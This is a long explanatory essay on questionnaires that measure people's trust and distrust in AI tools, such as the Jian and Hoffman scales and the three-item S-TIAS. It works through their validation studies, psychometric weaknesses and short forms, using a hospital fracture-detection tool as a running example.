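The comparison with a **novice** is about ability, and its meaning depends on who is answering. A senior radiologist may strongly agree that the tool beats a first-year trainee and still see no reason to prefer it to her own judgment. Lee and Moray's work on self-confidence suggests that reliance depends more on how the user compares the tool with herself.

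**Liking** is a preference. Madsen and Gregor put this item in a group called personal attachment, and the 2018 appendix suggests that "liking" would be a better name for the group. A clinician might like using the tool because it saves typing, or dislike it and still trust it completely.

By this count, only the items on confidence, safety and wariness are mainly about an attitude of trust or distrust, and half of the confidence item is about performance. Four others measure parts of perceived trustworthiness, and one measures enjoyment. The boundary is debatable, since trust depends partly on beliefs about performance. But because five of the eight items concern performance or preference, the score can rise without any change in the user's willingness to depend on the tool.

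### What the items leave out

No item covers the consequences of an error, so a clinician could give identical answers about a tool that sorts old X-rays for a teaching archive and one that checks for broken necks, if both were equally quick and accurate. The items also leave out her own vulnerability and her patient's, although Lee and See's definition of trust requires vulnerability.

The scale leaves out the Jian items on deception and integrity, so it also doesn't measure whether a tool's purpose is honest. If a maker tuned its tool to flag doubtful fractures in order to sell more follow-up scans, the tool could score as well as one tuned honestly until users noticed the false alarms.

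The items also do not cover when to disregard the tool's advice. Two of Schaefer's items are related to this, covering how often the robot warns people of potential risks and how often unexpected changes in its surroundings lead it astray. Hoffman and colleagues classed both as unsuitable for explainable AI. Their 2018 explanation satisfaction scale had an item on whether an explanation helps the user judge when to trust the tool and when not to, but the 2023 version omits it.

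These gaps matter because the researchers write in both versions that any measure of trust in this field must be able to detect mistrust and distrust. They also describe it in both as normal for a user to trust a system for some tasks and mistrust it for others. Yet respondents rate "the tool" as a whole, and only one item gives evidence of distrust, which is obscured when the items are averaged. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the scale cannot capture warranted distrust, meaning distrust of a system that deserves it.

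*Measures for explainable AI* describes the scale as focused on users' trust in machine-generated explanations, but none of the items mentions an explanation. If a hospital added explanations to its fracture tool and the score went up, the explanations might have caused the increase, but users would not have said that they trusted the explanations.

### Two users with the same score

Neither the 2018 nor the 2023 version includes instructions for combining the answers. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reverse-scoring the wariness item and averaging all eight items.

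Here are invented answers from two clinicians who use the same fracture tool:

| Item | Clinician A | Clinician B |
|---|---|---|
| Confident, works well | 4 | 4 |
| Predictable | 4 | 3 |
| Reliable, correct all the time | 2 | 5 |
| Safe to rely on for right answers | 3 | 5 |
| Works quickly | 5 | 2 |
| Wary (answer given) | 4 | 1 |
| Wary (after reversal) | 2 | 5 |
| Better than a novice | 4 | 3 |
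| Likes using it | 4 | 1 |
| **Average, with wariness reversed** | **28 / 8 = 3.5** | **28 / 8 = 3.5** |

Clinician A finds the tool quick, useful and enjoyable, but she knows it can be wrong and monitors it. Clinician B finds it slow and unpleasant but believes it is always correct. If the tool misses a fracture, B seems more likely to miss it too. On the three items that are mainly about trust or distrust, A averages 3.0 and B averages 4.7, but the other five items cancel this difference exactly, so the two clinicians get the same overall score.

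A researcher who forgot the reversal would calculate 3.75 for A and 3.0 for B, and conclude that A, the more cautious clinician, was more trusting. Reporting the eight answers separately would prevent both problems, at least in a small trial.

### Repeated measures and thresholds

*Measures for explainable AI* states that the scale's developers evaluated the measures only in "small-scale, targeted studies" and do not regard the scales as final.

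They also criticise all existing trust scales, including their own, for treating trust as static. Researchers typically measure it once, after participants have finished their tasks. The 2018 preprint describes a sceptical user who reads a good explanation and comes to trust the system with good reason. The system then makes a mistake that no human would make, and she stops believing any of its results, even the correct ones. After more explanations and experience, she learns when to rely on it. A single questionnaire would measure her trust at only one of these stages. For the same reason, the 2023 article objects to the metaphor of calibration, arguing that it implies trust settles at one ideal value.

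To address this, the researchers suggest measuring trust repeatedly, using selected items after individual cases and the full scale partway through a study and again at the end. They acknowledge that each extra questionnaire adds to the burden on participants. The advice also encourages others to shorten the scale, but neither version specifies which items to select. The researchers also recommend combining several kinds of measure, including tests of what users understand and how well they perform with the system, because they doubt that one kind can describe people and AI working together.

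Their last caveat is that a measure differs from a metric. A measure puts a number on something, while a metric, in their usage, is a threshold on that measure for making a decision. They give the example of a surgeon's success rate, where the threshold depends on the operation. A surgeon who operates on carpal tunnel syndrome, a common wrist complaint, might be in trouble with a rate below 90%, while a spinal surgeon with a rate of 90% would seem extraordinarily good. The 2018 preprint has "Metrics" in its title, although its authors write that they discuss only measurement. The title of the journal version has "Measures" instead.

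The researchers think thresholds have to come from policy, because a scale's definition doesn't supply them. A hospital whose clinicians average 3.5 therefore can't look up whether that is enough to put the fracture tool into routine use. It would have to decide what level of trust it wants, for which injuries, and what it will do if the score falls short. Setting a threshold is harder for trust than for surgery because, unlike a success rate, a trust score can be too high. The hospital might want both a lower and an upper limit, and an average close to 5 should worry it if the tool misses eight fractures in every hundred.

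## Do the scales hold up when tested on AI systems?

Jian and colleagues never tested their finished questionnaire, and Hoffman and colleagues left most of the testing of theirs to others. In 2008, Spain and colleagues tested the Jian scale on automation and found that its trust and distrust items formed two factors, although Jian and colleagues had treated them as opposite ends of one dimension. Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann ran the first test of both scales on AI in 2023, with participants who interacted with an AI that estimated property values. The Hoffman scale fitted the data well after the researchers removed one item. The Jian scale reached an acceptable fit only with two factors and two items removed.

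Scharowski and colleagues, who include all three of those researchers, call this work preliminary. A wrong house price puts nobody in danger, and the AI performed well throughout, so the study could not show whether scores fall when a system fails. The group designed a much larger experiment to address both limitations.

### An experiment with four videos

Scharowski and colleagues preregistered the experiment, putting their predictions on record before collecting any data. They recruited 1,500 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and kept 1,485 of them. Each person watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, and filled in the questionnaires after each, giving 2,970 sets of answers. People who saw the chatbot work properly saw the car fail, and vice versa.

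The working chatbot correctly answered very simple questions, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant. The failing one said that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown. The working car drove through a city without incident, while the failing car approached a crosswalk and did not seem to slow down for a pedestrian. Participants also rated the risk of each scene from 0 to 100.

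| Video | Perceived risk (0–100) | Jian trust items (1–7) | Jian distrust items (1–7) | Hoffman scale (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, working | 8 | 4.57 | 2.31 | 3.55 |
| Chatbot, failing | 46 | 2.00 | 4.81 | 1.73 |
| Car, working | 39 | 4.10 | 2.90 | 3.14 |
| Car, failing | 89 | 2.06 | 4.95 | 1.65 |

As the researchers had predicted, people gave the working systems far higher trust scores and lower distrust scores. Whether the AI worked accounted for about half of the variance in Hoffman scores, and whether it was a car or a chatbot accounted for about 1%.

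That 1% matters for high-stakes tools. The failing car nearly hit a pedestrian, while the failing chatbot got the colour of the sky wrong. Participants thought the car was about twice as risky, but the two had almost the same trust scores, as one would expect from a questionnaire with no item on the consequences of an error. However, both scores were near the bottom of the scale, so the car's had little room to fall further. Among the working systems, the car scored 0.41 points lower than the chatbot.

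The working chatbot made no mistakes, yet its trust rating averaged only 3.55 out of 5. A hospital whose clinicians give a fracture tool an average of 3.5 therefore shouldn't assume that the result is poor, although a chatbot that answers questions about mice and elephants is not an ideal comparison for a medical device.

### How well the models fitted

The Hoffman results appear in the preprint that Scharowski and colleagues posted in early 2024. The 2025 conference paper covers only the Jian scale, and a footnote refers readers to the online supplement for the Hoffman scale. The two versions also differ in how they treat the Jian scale.

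| Scale and model | Reported in | CFI (0.95 or higher) | RMSEA (0.06 or lower) | SRMR (0.08 or lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian, one factor, all 12 items | Both | 0.887 | 0.157 | 0.085 |
| Jian, two factors, without items 4 and 12 | Preprint | 0.961 | 0.110 | 0.053 |
| Jian, two factors, all 12 items | Conference paper | 0.952 | 0.103 | 0.051 |
| Hoffman, one factor, all 8 items | Preprint | 0.986 | 0.073 | 0.021 |

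The one-factor model of the Jian scale failed on all three indices. For the preprint, the researchers then ran an exploratory factor analysis, which finds groups of related items without the groups being specified in advance. It produced a trust factor and a distrust factor, but two items were problematic. Item 12, on familiarity, had little in common with the rest, and the two factors explained only a quarter of the variance in its answers.

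Item 4, on wariness, loaded about equally on both factors (0.46 on trust and 0.42 on distrust, after reversal). Hoffman and colleagues considered the first four Jian items interchangeable and kept only this one for their own scale, but it turned out to be the least clearly tied to distrust of the four.

Without these two items, the two-factor model met the cut-offs for CFI and SRMR but still missed the one for RMSEA by a wide margin. The researchers had also used the same answers to find the model and to test it, which tends to make the fit look better than it is. For the conference paper, they took the two-factor model from earlier research and kept all twelve items. The fit was about as good, so the case for dropping items is weaker than the preprint suggests. Both versions advise averaging the trust items and the distrust items separately, without reversing any items or reporting a combined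 score.

The one-factor model of the Hoffman scale met the cutoffs for two fit indices and narrowly missed the cutoff for RMSEA, with a value that many researchers accept. The scale's alpha was 0.95. The preprint recommends using the scale to measure trust as a single score.

However, this result can't show whether trust and distrust are one attitude or two. A factor accounts for what several items have in common, and the Hoffman scale has only one negative item, so distrust couldn't form its own factor even if it were entirely separate from trust. The Hoffman scale may therefore have passed the test that the Jian scale failed partly because it barely measures distrust.

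### What the extreme contrasts did to the statistics

An alpha of 0.95 with eight items implies a mean correlation of about 0.70 between items. That is remarkably high for a set that includes speed, predictability, a comparison with a novice and whether the respondent likes using the system. One explanation is that almost everyone gives a chatbot that gets basic facts wrong poor ratings on every item.

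Pooling answers about good and bad systems can create correlations between items that are otherwise unrelated. Let r be the correlation between two items among people who watched the same video, and let d be the gap between the averages for the good and the bad video, in standard deviations. If half of the answers come from each video and the gap is the same for both items, then

pooled correlation = (r + d²/4) / (1 + d²/4)

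If two items are uncorrelated within each video (r = 0), but the average for each item is two standard deviations higher for one video than for the other, their pooled correlation is (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) = 0.50. Eight such items would have an alpha of 0.89, and a one-factor model would fit them perfectly, but the factor would only reflect which video people had seen. In this experiment, the average Hoffman score differed between the two chatbots by 1.82 points, or about 2.3 standard deviations.

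The researchers also fitted the models to each video separately, which removes this effect. The one-factor model of the Hoffman scale still fit well. CFI ranged from 0.959 to 0.992, and RMSEA met the cut-off for three videos and missed it only for the working chatbot, at 0.089. Pooling alone therefore doesn't explain the good fit. The alpha of 0.95 comes from the pooled answers, though, and would probably be lower in a trial of one tool with moderate strengths and weaknesses.

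The Jian scale did worse, and even its trimmed two-factor version fitted acceptably only for the video of the failing chatbot (CFI 0.982, RMSEA 0.064). For the other three videos, CFI was between 0.934 and 0.943, and RMSEA was between 0.109 and 0.120. Scharowski and colleagues advise users to check the scale's fit before interpreting the scores. A hospital with twenty clinicians can't do this, because factor analysis needs hundreds of respondents. For small samples, the researchers suggest sharing the data so that others can pool them.

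A single factor fits the answers well within each video, but that factor could equally be trust or a general impression of how good the system is, which would affect answers about speed and reliability alike. The preprint raises a similar concern that the Jian scale may accurately measure something related to trust, such as perceived trustworthiness, rather than trust itself.

The participants also only watched and had nothing to lose, so the experiment tested the questionnaires largely without the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust. The researchers acknowledge that the scales still need testing with other forms of interaction and in other applications, including medical diagnosis.

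### Is distrust a separate attitude?

Scharowski and Perrig (2023), in *Distrust in (X)AI*, trace the case for treating trust and distrust as two attitudes to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who saw them as different ways of coping with an uncertain world. In his account, a person who trusts puts bad outcomes out of mind and goes ahead, while a person who distrusts concentrates on them and takes precautions. Luhmann also thought that distrust involves stronger emotions.

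Lewicki and colleagues put this on a grid, with trust on one axis and distrust on the other. A person can have both, as Roosevelt and Stalin are supposed to have done towards each other during the Second World War. The grid also separates two people who would both report low trust and so look the same on a single scale. A clinician on her first day with a fracture tool has no reason yet to trust or distrust it, while a colleague who has seen it miss several fractures has good reason to distrust it. If the newcomer answers 2 to all twelve Jian items, reversing the distrust items gives her a combined score of 3.67, close to the midpoint of 4, which would wrongly suggest that she has a moderately good opinion of the tool.

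Several studies of other technology support the distinction between trust and distrust. *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), a survey of experiments on user trust, cites studies of online banking and online shopping in which trust and distrust coexisted. It also cites a recommender system that performed better when its makers predicted distrust as well as trust. That result is hard to attribute to questionnaire wording, but it is more about whether extra data is useful than about how people's attitudes are structured.

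Schoorman, Mayer and Davis, who had earlier defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, objected that little is gained by treating trust and distrust separately if they are opposites. They saw no sound evidence that the two concepts differ, and complained that researchers who claimed to measure distrust had merely reversed their measures of trust.

This complaint leads to the main technical objection, which is that negatively worded items can produce a second factor by themselves. Scharowski and Perrig describe three ways in which it happens:

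- Some respondents stop reading closely after a few items and give the same answer to all of them, whatever the wording.
- Others read carefully but do not see a negative word as the opposite that the researcher had in mind, particularly in studies across cultures.
- People with no strong opinion may choose answers near the middle for both kinds of item. They can reasonably agree a little that a tool is dependable and also that they are suspicious of it.

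An older simulation by Schmitt and Stuits found that careless answers from only 10% of respondents are enough to distort the factors. Suppose, for example, that distrust is just low trust, and that among attentive respondents, two items worded in the same direction correlate at 0.6 and two worded in opposite directions at −0.6. Now suppose one respondent in ten ticks the same number for every item, and these numbers have the same average and spread as everyone else's answers. The correlation between items worded in the same direction becomes 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.64, and between items worded in opposite directions it becomes 0.9 × (−0.6) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.44. A two-factor model would put the correlation between "trust" and "distrust" at −0.44 / 0.64, or −0.69. A researcher could easily mistake this for evidence that trust and distrust are separate attitudes.

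In the video experiment, the two Jian scores correlated at −0.70. This does not prove that respondents were careless. The researchers included two items that told respondents which answer to choose, and they excluded 15 people for other problems, such as unfinished surveys, but none for failing these checks. Few respondents, then, were probably answering without reading, but such checks can't detect a careful reader who misunderstands an item or has no strong opinion.

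Pooling answers across the four videos also makes trust and distrust look more opposed than they were. Based on the averages and standard deviations in the conference paper, the covariance between the two scores over all answers is an estimated −2.12, and differences between the videos account for about −1.34 of it. The remaining −0.78 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.46 among people who watched the same video. Someone who trusted the working car more than other viewers did was therefore only moderately likely to distrust it less.

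Scharowski and colleagues also compared trust and distrust scores with answers to a questionnaire on emotions, and they take the results as a sign that trust and distrust are distinct attitudes. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings, but distrust at only −0.17. With negative feelings, distrust correlated at 0.46 and trust at −0.32. If distrust were simply trust reversed, both scores should correlate equally strongly with any given emotion, with opposite signs.

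The correlations between trust, distrust and emotions are better evidence than the fit of a factor model, but a habit of agreeing could produce the same pattern. People who tend to choose high numbers will report more trust, more distrust and more of every emotion. This strengthens the correlations of trust with positive feelings and of distrust with negative feelings, and weakens the negative correlations of trust with negative feelings and of distrust with positive feelings.

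The loadings suggest that the two factors don't reflect subject matter, even though the distrust items are mostly about deceit and harm and several trust items are about performance. "The AI has integrity" is about honesty, but it loaded at 0.84 on the trust factor and had no notable loading on distrust. Respondents seem to have grouped it with the other favourable statements rather than with the other statements about honesty. The remaining explanations are a real difference between trust and distrust, an effect of wording, or both.

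The same problem arose with the System Usability Scale, a common questionnaire on how easy software is to use, when its positive and negative items split into two factors. Lewis and Sauro recommended ignoring the split because it made no theoretical sense. Scharowski and Perrig argue that trust is different because decades of theory support separating it from distrust. That theory is a good reason to look for two attitudes, but it can't show that these items measure them, and Scharowski and Perrig leave the question open.

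A more direct test would separate the effect of a statement's wording from the attitude it measures. Researchers could add statements such as "The tool is unreliable", which is negative but about performance, and "I have no reason to be suspicious of the tool", which is about distrust but favourable to the tool. They could also check whether distrust predicts something that trust does not. For example, Scharowski and colleagues propose testing whether high distrust predicts reliance better than low trust does.

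In the meantime, reporting separate scores for trust and distrust is safer. If distrust is only low trust, one score will be high when the other is low, and the researcher will have lost very little by reporting both.

### Positive bias

Gutzwiller and colleagues reported in 2019 that the Jian scale may have a positive bias, meaning that its scores may overstate how much people trust a system. The order of the items may be one cause. All five distrust items come before the seven trust items, and respondents who have just declined to call a system deceptive or harmful might then rate it more favorably. Presenting the items in random order would reduce this risk.

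The results of the video experiment suggest another source. Reversing the average distrust scores, here by subtracting them from 8, makes them comparable with the trust scores:

| Video | Trust items | Distrust items, reversed | All 12 items combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, working | 4.57 | 5.69 | 5.04 |
| Chatbot, failing | 2.00 | 3.19 | 2.50 |
| Car, working | 4.10 | 5.10 | 4.52 |
| Car, failing | 2.06 | 3.05 | 2.47 |

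In every case, scores on the distrust items are about one point more favourable than scores on the trust items. People may be reluctant to call a machine deceptive or underhanded when it merely works poorly. As a result, the combined score that Jian and colleagues intended is 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the average of the trust items alone. Two hospitals that survey equally trusting clinicians could report different figures because only one combines the two sets of items.

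### Do different scales measure the same trust?

In the preprint, Hoffman scores and Jian trust scores correlated at 0.93. Pooling inflates this figure too, but the same kind of calculation as before still gives about 0.87 within a single video. This is not very surprising, because both questionnaires include items on confidence in the system and its reliability.

The Jian scale agrees much less well with a questionnaire that Chancey and colleagues adapted in 2017 from one by Madsen and Gregor. The Chancey scale has separate items on performance, process and purpose, the three bases of trust in Lee and See's theory. Researchers at Old Dominion University compared the two scales in 2024, using the answers of 129 students from four earlier experiments. The students had used a simple flight simulator in which an imperfect alarm system helped them monitor the aircraft while they did other tasks,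 such as tracking a target with a joystick.

The researchers used a form of factor analysis that separates differences between people from changes in one person's answers over time. Trust and distrust were again separate factors of the Jian scale. The Jian and Chancey scales were only weakly related overall. The Jian trust factor weakly or moderately predicted all three parts of the Chancey scale, but the distrust factor predicted none of them. The researchers concluded that the Jian scale is unsuitable for studies that base their argument on Lee and See's theory, at least if the score includes the distrust items.

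In three of the four earlier experiments, whether a change in the task appeared to affect trust depended on which of the two scales was used. For instance, students who did three tasks at once reported more trust on the Jian scale than students who did two, but there was no such difference on the Chancey scale. A team that had used only one scale would have had no sign that the other led to a different conclusion.

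The students all used the same kind of alarm, so no contrast like the one between a sensible chatbot and an absurd one pushed the scores together. This is closer to an ordinary trial of a single tool than the video experiment was. But 129 people is a small sample for such a complicated model, and a simulator alarm is much simpler than most AI.

### What happens when researchers reword the items

All of these results apply to particular wordings. Scharowski and colleagues replaced "the system" with "the AI" throughout the Jian scale and, in the preprint, replaced "the tool" with "the AI" in the Hoffman scale. They cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI make changes of this kind to published questionnaires, and note that researchers rarely test a scale again afterwards. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification*, the 2025 review of the Jian scale, attributes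 the popularity of trust questionnaires to their availability and ease of use. Researchers are probably tempted to adjust them for the same reasons.

Experiments by Langer and colleagues found that people judge the same technology differently depending on whether researchers call it an algorithm, a computer program or artificial intelligence. A clinician might be more wary of "the AI" than of "the fracture tool". If one hospital's questionnaire uses the first phrase and another's uses the second, part of the difference between their scores could be due to the name.

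Larger changes to a questionnaire can alter what it measures. Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, in *On a Scale of 1 to 5*, tested several instruments on 122 people in the United States before a planned study of chatbots. They adapted a questionnaire that distinguishes several kinds of fairness at work, but in the new version all the items behaved as a single factor. Alpha was still adequate, so a researcher who checked only alpha would have seen no problem.

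Even a scale designed for AI systems may not work as expected. Tolsdorf and colleagues also used the twelve-item Human-Computer Trust Scale, whose makers had designed it for "intelligent systems" and tested it. The scale was meant to measure four factors, but the answers supported only three. The sample was small, and a larger one might have supported all four. The researchers call for a shared record of such failures, because other teams now have no easy way to learn of them.

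For the Hoffman scale, Scharowski and colleagues recommend keeping the wording they tested and the five-point answer format. A hospital that does this can at least compare its scores with those from the videos. It can't make that comparison if it drops items or replaces "the AI" with "the fracture assistant". McGrath and colleagues have since tested the Jian scale together with a short form, but most teams that shorten or reword a questionnaire don't test the new version.

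## What is lost when a trust questionnaire is cut to a few questions?

A clinician can easily answer the Jian scale's 12 questions once, at the end of a trial. But if the hospital wanted to track her trust from case to case and gave her the scale after each of 30 X-rays, she would have to answer 360 questions. A three-item short form would reduce that to 90, and a single question would reduce it to 30.

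McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, point out that a twelve-item scale interrupts and may influence people's work with an AI. Researchers therefore usually give it at the end of a task, although trust can rise and fall along the way. Ding, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Risk Reduction*, used a six-item questionnaire in a national survey in China because long questionnaires lower response rates and the quality of answers.

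In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify 216 images with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Its accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to about 45%, and then recovered. Participants rated their trust and their distrust five times, with one question for each. At the third rating, just after the worst advice, they reported less trust than before. A questionnaire given only at the end, when the advice was good again, could not have recorded that drop.

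There is less evidence that long questionnaires disturb the behaviour under study. In *Questioning trust in AI research*, Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026) gave 149 people a shorter or longer trust questionnaire before either the first or second block of an AI-assisted task. They found no effect on how often people agreed with the AI or how long they took. With so few people split into four groups, they could have missed a small effect, and nobody had to fill in a questionnaire after every case. A better reason to keep questionnaires short in a hospital is that clinicians need the time for patients.

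### From twelve items to three

Kohn and colleagues advise researchers who need a shorter measure to take items from a tested scale rather than write their own. McGrath and colleagues did this with the Jian scale. They ran two studies to test the full scale and choose the items, and two more to test the short form, the S-TIAS. All four were vignette studies with participants in the United States.

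The first two studies had 270 participants each. Every participant read about one AI application, filled in the Jian scale and reported how likely they were to follow the system's recommendations. In the first study, the application was a self-driving car, an assistant for choosing a phone plan or a medical diagnosis app, and it performed either well or badly. The second study replaced the medical app with one for booking flights and varied integrity, meaning whether the AI treated the user fairly. Participants trusted the better version of every application more, by 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations. Average trust in the medical app was 4.66 out of 7 when it performed well and 2.66 when it performed badly.

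To choose the items, the researchers checked how strongly each one correlated with the rest of the scale and with people's intentions, and how removing it changed alpha and the mean correlation between items. Three items were most often among the best. The table gives the range of correlations for these three and for six of the nine dropped items, across the applications in both studies.

| Item | Correlation with the rest of the scale | Correlation with intentions | In the short form |
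|---|---|---|---|
| I can trust the system | 0.84–0.91 | 0.81–0.92 | Yes |
| I am confident in the system | 0.83–0.93 | 0.77–0.89 | Yes |
| The system is reliable | 0.76–0.88 | 0.71–0.92 | Yes |
| The system is dependable | 0.75–0.90 | 0.74–0.92 | No |
| I am wary of the system | 0.71–0.86 | 0.63–0.79 | No |
| The system has integrity | 0.63–0.78 | 0.53–0.78 | No |
| The system's actions will be harmful | 0.57–0.74 | 0.43–0.68 | No |
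| The system behaves in an underhanded manner | 0.46–0.76 | 0.31–0.73 | No |
| I am familiar with the system | 0.33–0.39 | 0.29–0.42 | No |

This procedure favours items that resemble the others. An item on harm covers something that most of the scale leaves out, so it correlates less with the total and gets dropped, even if harm is important. The total also contains seven trust items and only five distrust items, and McGrath and colleagues found that the two kinds formed separate factors, so the trust items had an advantage. The statements about intentions were also all favourable (for example, "I would follow the system's recommendation"), so a habit of agreeing would have favoured the trust items too.

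The three-item version dropped every item on integrity, deception, harm and wariness. The researchers suggest that performance matters most when people decide whether to trust an AI. That may be true, but the selection procedure could have produced the same three items even if people cared a great deal about integrity.

The short form has no distrust items, so it can't provide the separate distrust score that Scharowski and colleagues recommend. It also has no negative items to offset respondents' habit of agreeing with statements. A short form can keep distrust items, as the four-item version in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)* does.

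### How the short form performed

The last two studies had 182 and 180 participants and used only the phone-plan assistant. In the third study, the poor assistant recommended a plan with bad reception and too little data, and the user was stuck with it for six months. In the fourth, the dishonest assistant put plans from paying providers at the top of the list without saying so, and the user paid more than necessary. Other participants read about an assistant that found the best plan. Half of the participants in each study filled in the full scale and half the short form.

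| Study and scale | Alpha | Average trust, bad assistant | Average trust, good assistant | Gap in standard deviations (d) | Variance in intentions explained by the whole model | Part added by trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, 12 items | 0.95 | 3.45 | 5.05 | 1.6 | 80% | 27 points |
| Performance, 3 items | 0.97 | 2.66 | 5.22 | 2.1 | 85% | 23 points |
| Integrity, 12 items | 0.95 | 3.19 | 4.79 | 1.8 | 76% | 19 points |
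| Integrity, 3 items | 0.97 | 2.92 | 5.30 | 1.9 | 88% | 37 points |

The short form separated the good assistants from the bad ones at least as well as the full scale did. Its scores were also sensitive to dishonesty, although none of its items mentions dishonesty.

The figures of 85% and 88% are the variance in intentions explained by trust together with age, education, gender, general propensity to trust people and machines, and which assistant the participant had read about. Without the trust score, the other factors explained 63% of the variance in the third study and 51% in the fourth. Trust therefore added a good deal, but much less than 85% or 88%.

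The model's outcome measure was also a set of ratings. Minutes after rating their trust, participants rated on another seven-point scale whether they would follow the assistant's recommendation. Someone who has just called an assistant trustworthy will probably want to give a consistent answer. The researchers had also used correlations with intentions to choose the items, though they tested the short form on new people. They acknowledge that people don't always act on their intentions and call for studies of actual behaviour.

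The short form's scores also aren't interchangeable with scores on the full scale. Its average was 0.79 points lower than the full scale's for the assistant that performed badly, and 0.17 points higher for the one that performed well. We would expect this because the short form drops the distrust items and the item on familiarity. People are reluctant to call a poor system deceptive, and familiarity has little to do with a system's quality. A hospital that switches from twelve items to three halfway through a trial could see its average score fall without any change in the clinicians' trust.

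### Precision and breadth

The formula for alpha shows what shortening normally costs. Twelve items with an alpha of 0.95 have a mean correlation of about 0.61. Three items that correlate at this typical level would have

alpha = (3 × 0.61) / (1 + 2 × 0.61) = 1.83 / 2.22 = 0.82

The shorter scale's reliability is still acceptable by the usual standard, but each person's score is less precise. The typical error in a score is the standard deviation times √(1 − alpha). If clinicians' scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the typical error is 0.27 points with twelve items and 0.51 with three.

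Suppose one clinician's score on three such items rises by half a point in a month. Each of her two scores has a typical error of 0.51, so the typical error in the difference is 0.51 × √2, or 0.72, and the rise may be due to error alone. For the average of 20 clinicians, the errors largely cancel out, and the typical error in the change is only 0.72 / √20, or 0.16. So even an ordinary short form can be precise enough to follow a group, though not one person.

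The S-TIAS avoids this loss of precision because its items are not typical of the scale. Three items reach an alpha of 0.97 only if they correlate at about 0.92:

alpha = (3 × 0.92) / (1 + 2 × 0.92) = 2.76 / 2.84 = 0.97

This correlation is high partly because it pools answers about good and bad assistants. The two groups' averages were about two standard deviations apart, so the correlation among people who read the same description was probably closer to 0.84, which gives an alpha of about 0.94. Even so, respondents treated "I can trust", "I am confident in" and "reliable" almost as synonyms.

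The short form therefore measures a general favourable impression very consistently, but little else. If the three items correlate with one another at 0.92, any one of them would correlate at about 0.97 with the average of all three. The second and third questions protect against a misread word or a slip of the mouse, but they add almost no new information.

### Asking a single question

*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* (2022) provides some of the best evidence for using a single question. It compared one question with two established questionnaires, one of them Malle and Ullman's, in a scenario about sorting COVID-19 patients by urgency. All three were equally sensitive to changes in trust. The researchers limit this conclusion to scenarios with "distinct breaks in trust". That limit matters because nearly any question about trust will produce lower ratings after an obvious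 error, but a hospital may need to detect a slow decline in trust after a software update makes its fracture tool slightly worse at reading ribs.

Researchers can also ask a single question about each case. In an experiment reported in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026), 418 people in the United Kingdom looked at 15 AI assessments of skin lesions and used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its accuracy. Some had learned beforehand that blurring or rotating an image could change the AI's assessment, while others had received very little information. The two groups' ratings differed, though not in every analysis. A 30-item questionnaire about the system as a whole showed no reliable difference between the groups after the researchers adjusted for participants' backgrounds.

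This doesn't mean that one question is more sensitive than thirty, because each person answered the trust question 15 times and the researchers could average the answers. The question also asked about particular predictions, which is probably what the long questionnaire lacked. If clinicians rated their trust in the fracture tool after every X-ray, the hospital could check whether they trusted it less on the images it misread. A questionnaire at the end of the month couldn't show this.

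Across the three sliders, trust correlated at 0.93 with trustworthiness and at 0.87 with estimated accuracy, and Ventura and colleagues combined trust and trustworthiness into one measure. A single question that uses the word "trust" may therefore mostly measure how accurate people think a system is. A longer questionnaire might have the same problem, but researchers could use its separate items to check for it.

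The survey by Ding and colleagues shows what can go wrong when a short form covers a broad range of topics. They measured people's propensity to trust automated technology with a six-item version of a fourteen-item questionnaire, which the questionnaire's makers had tested. The short version covers four topics: general readiness to engage with such technology, and beliefs about its competence, benevolence and integrity. The main analysis used answers from 6,617 people. The two items on general readiness correlated at 0.70, but the two on competence correlated at only 0.13, which corresponds to an alpha of 0.23.

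One of the two competence items was reverse-scored and concerned wariness. The researchers dropped it and measured competence with the single statement "Automated technological systems are competent". They argue that the dropped item measured something other than competence, and that reverse-scored items often add noise. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers can't tell from a low correlation between two items which item was the problem. In a longer scale, they could have compared each item with several others. Losing the wariness item is also awkward because the study is about trust that goes together with vigilance.

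According to research cited by Ding and colleagues, a single question can work well when the idea it measures is narrow, clear and easy to understand. The belief that a technology is competent arguably meets this description, but trust as Lee and See define it doesn't, because it involves a goal, uncertainty and vulnerability. Respondents who see only the word "trust" have to decide for themselves which of these to consider.

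Keeping the topics separate was still useful. People who believed more strongly in the technology's benevolence saw less risk in AI, while those who were generally more ready to engage with it saw slightly more. Averaging all the items would have hidden these opposite relationships.

### What a short form is good for

Short forms suit comparisons between versions of a tool. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used the S-TIAS in an experiment where people made real decisions. The 162 participants checked an AI's answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, and about 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could search the full article, another saw three relevant passages, and a third read an explanation written by a second AI.

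| What participants could use to check the answers | Trust in the AI that gave the answers (1–7) | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 4.1 | 71.5% |
| Three passages | 4.3 | 64.7% |
| AI explanation | 5.4 | 86.5% |

The short form detected a clear difference between the groups, and people with higher scores accepted more answers (correlation 0.57). But only 70% of the answers were right, and the group with the highest trust accepted far more than that and was the worst at spotting wrong ones. A product team that picked the design with the highest trust score would have picked the one whose users accepted the most wrong answers.

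Irons and colleagues also asked participants the same three questions about the material they had used to check the AI's answers. The averages were 5.7, 5.5 and 5.7, so people did not trust the explanations more than they trusted the articles or passages. The explanations had instead raised trust in the AI they were supposed to help people check. With a twelve-item scale, asking about both the AI and the material would have taken 24 questions, and the researchers might well have asked about only one.

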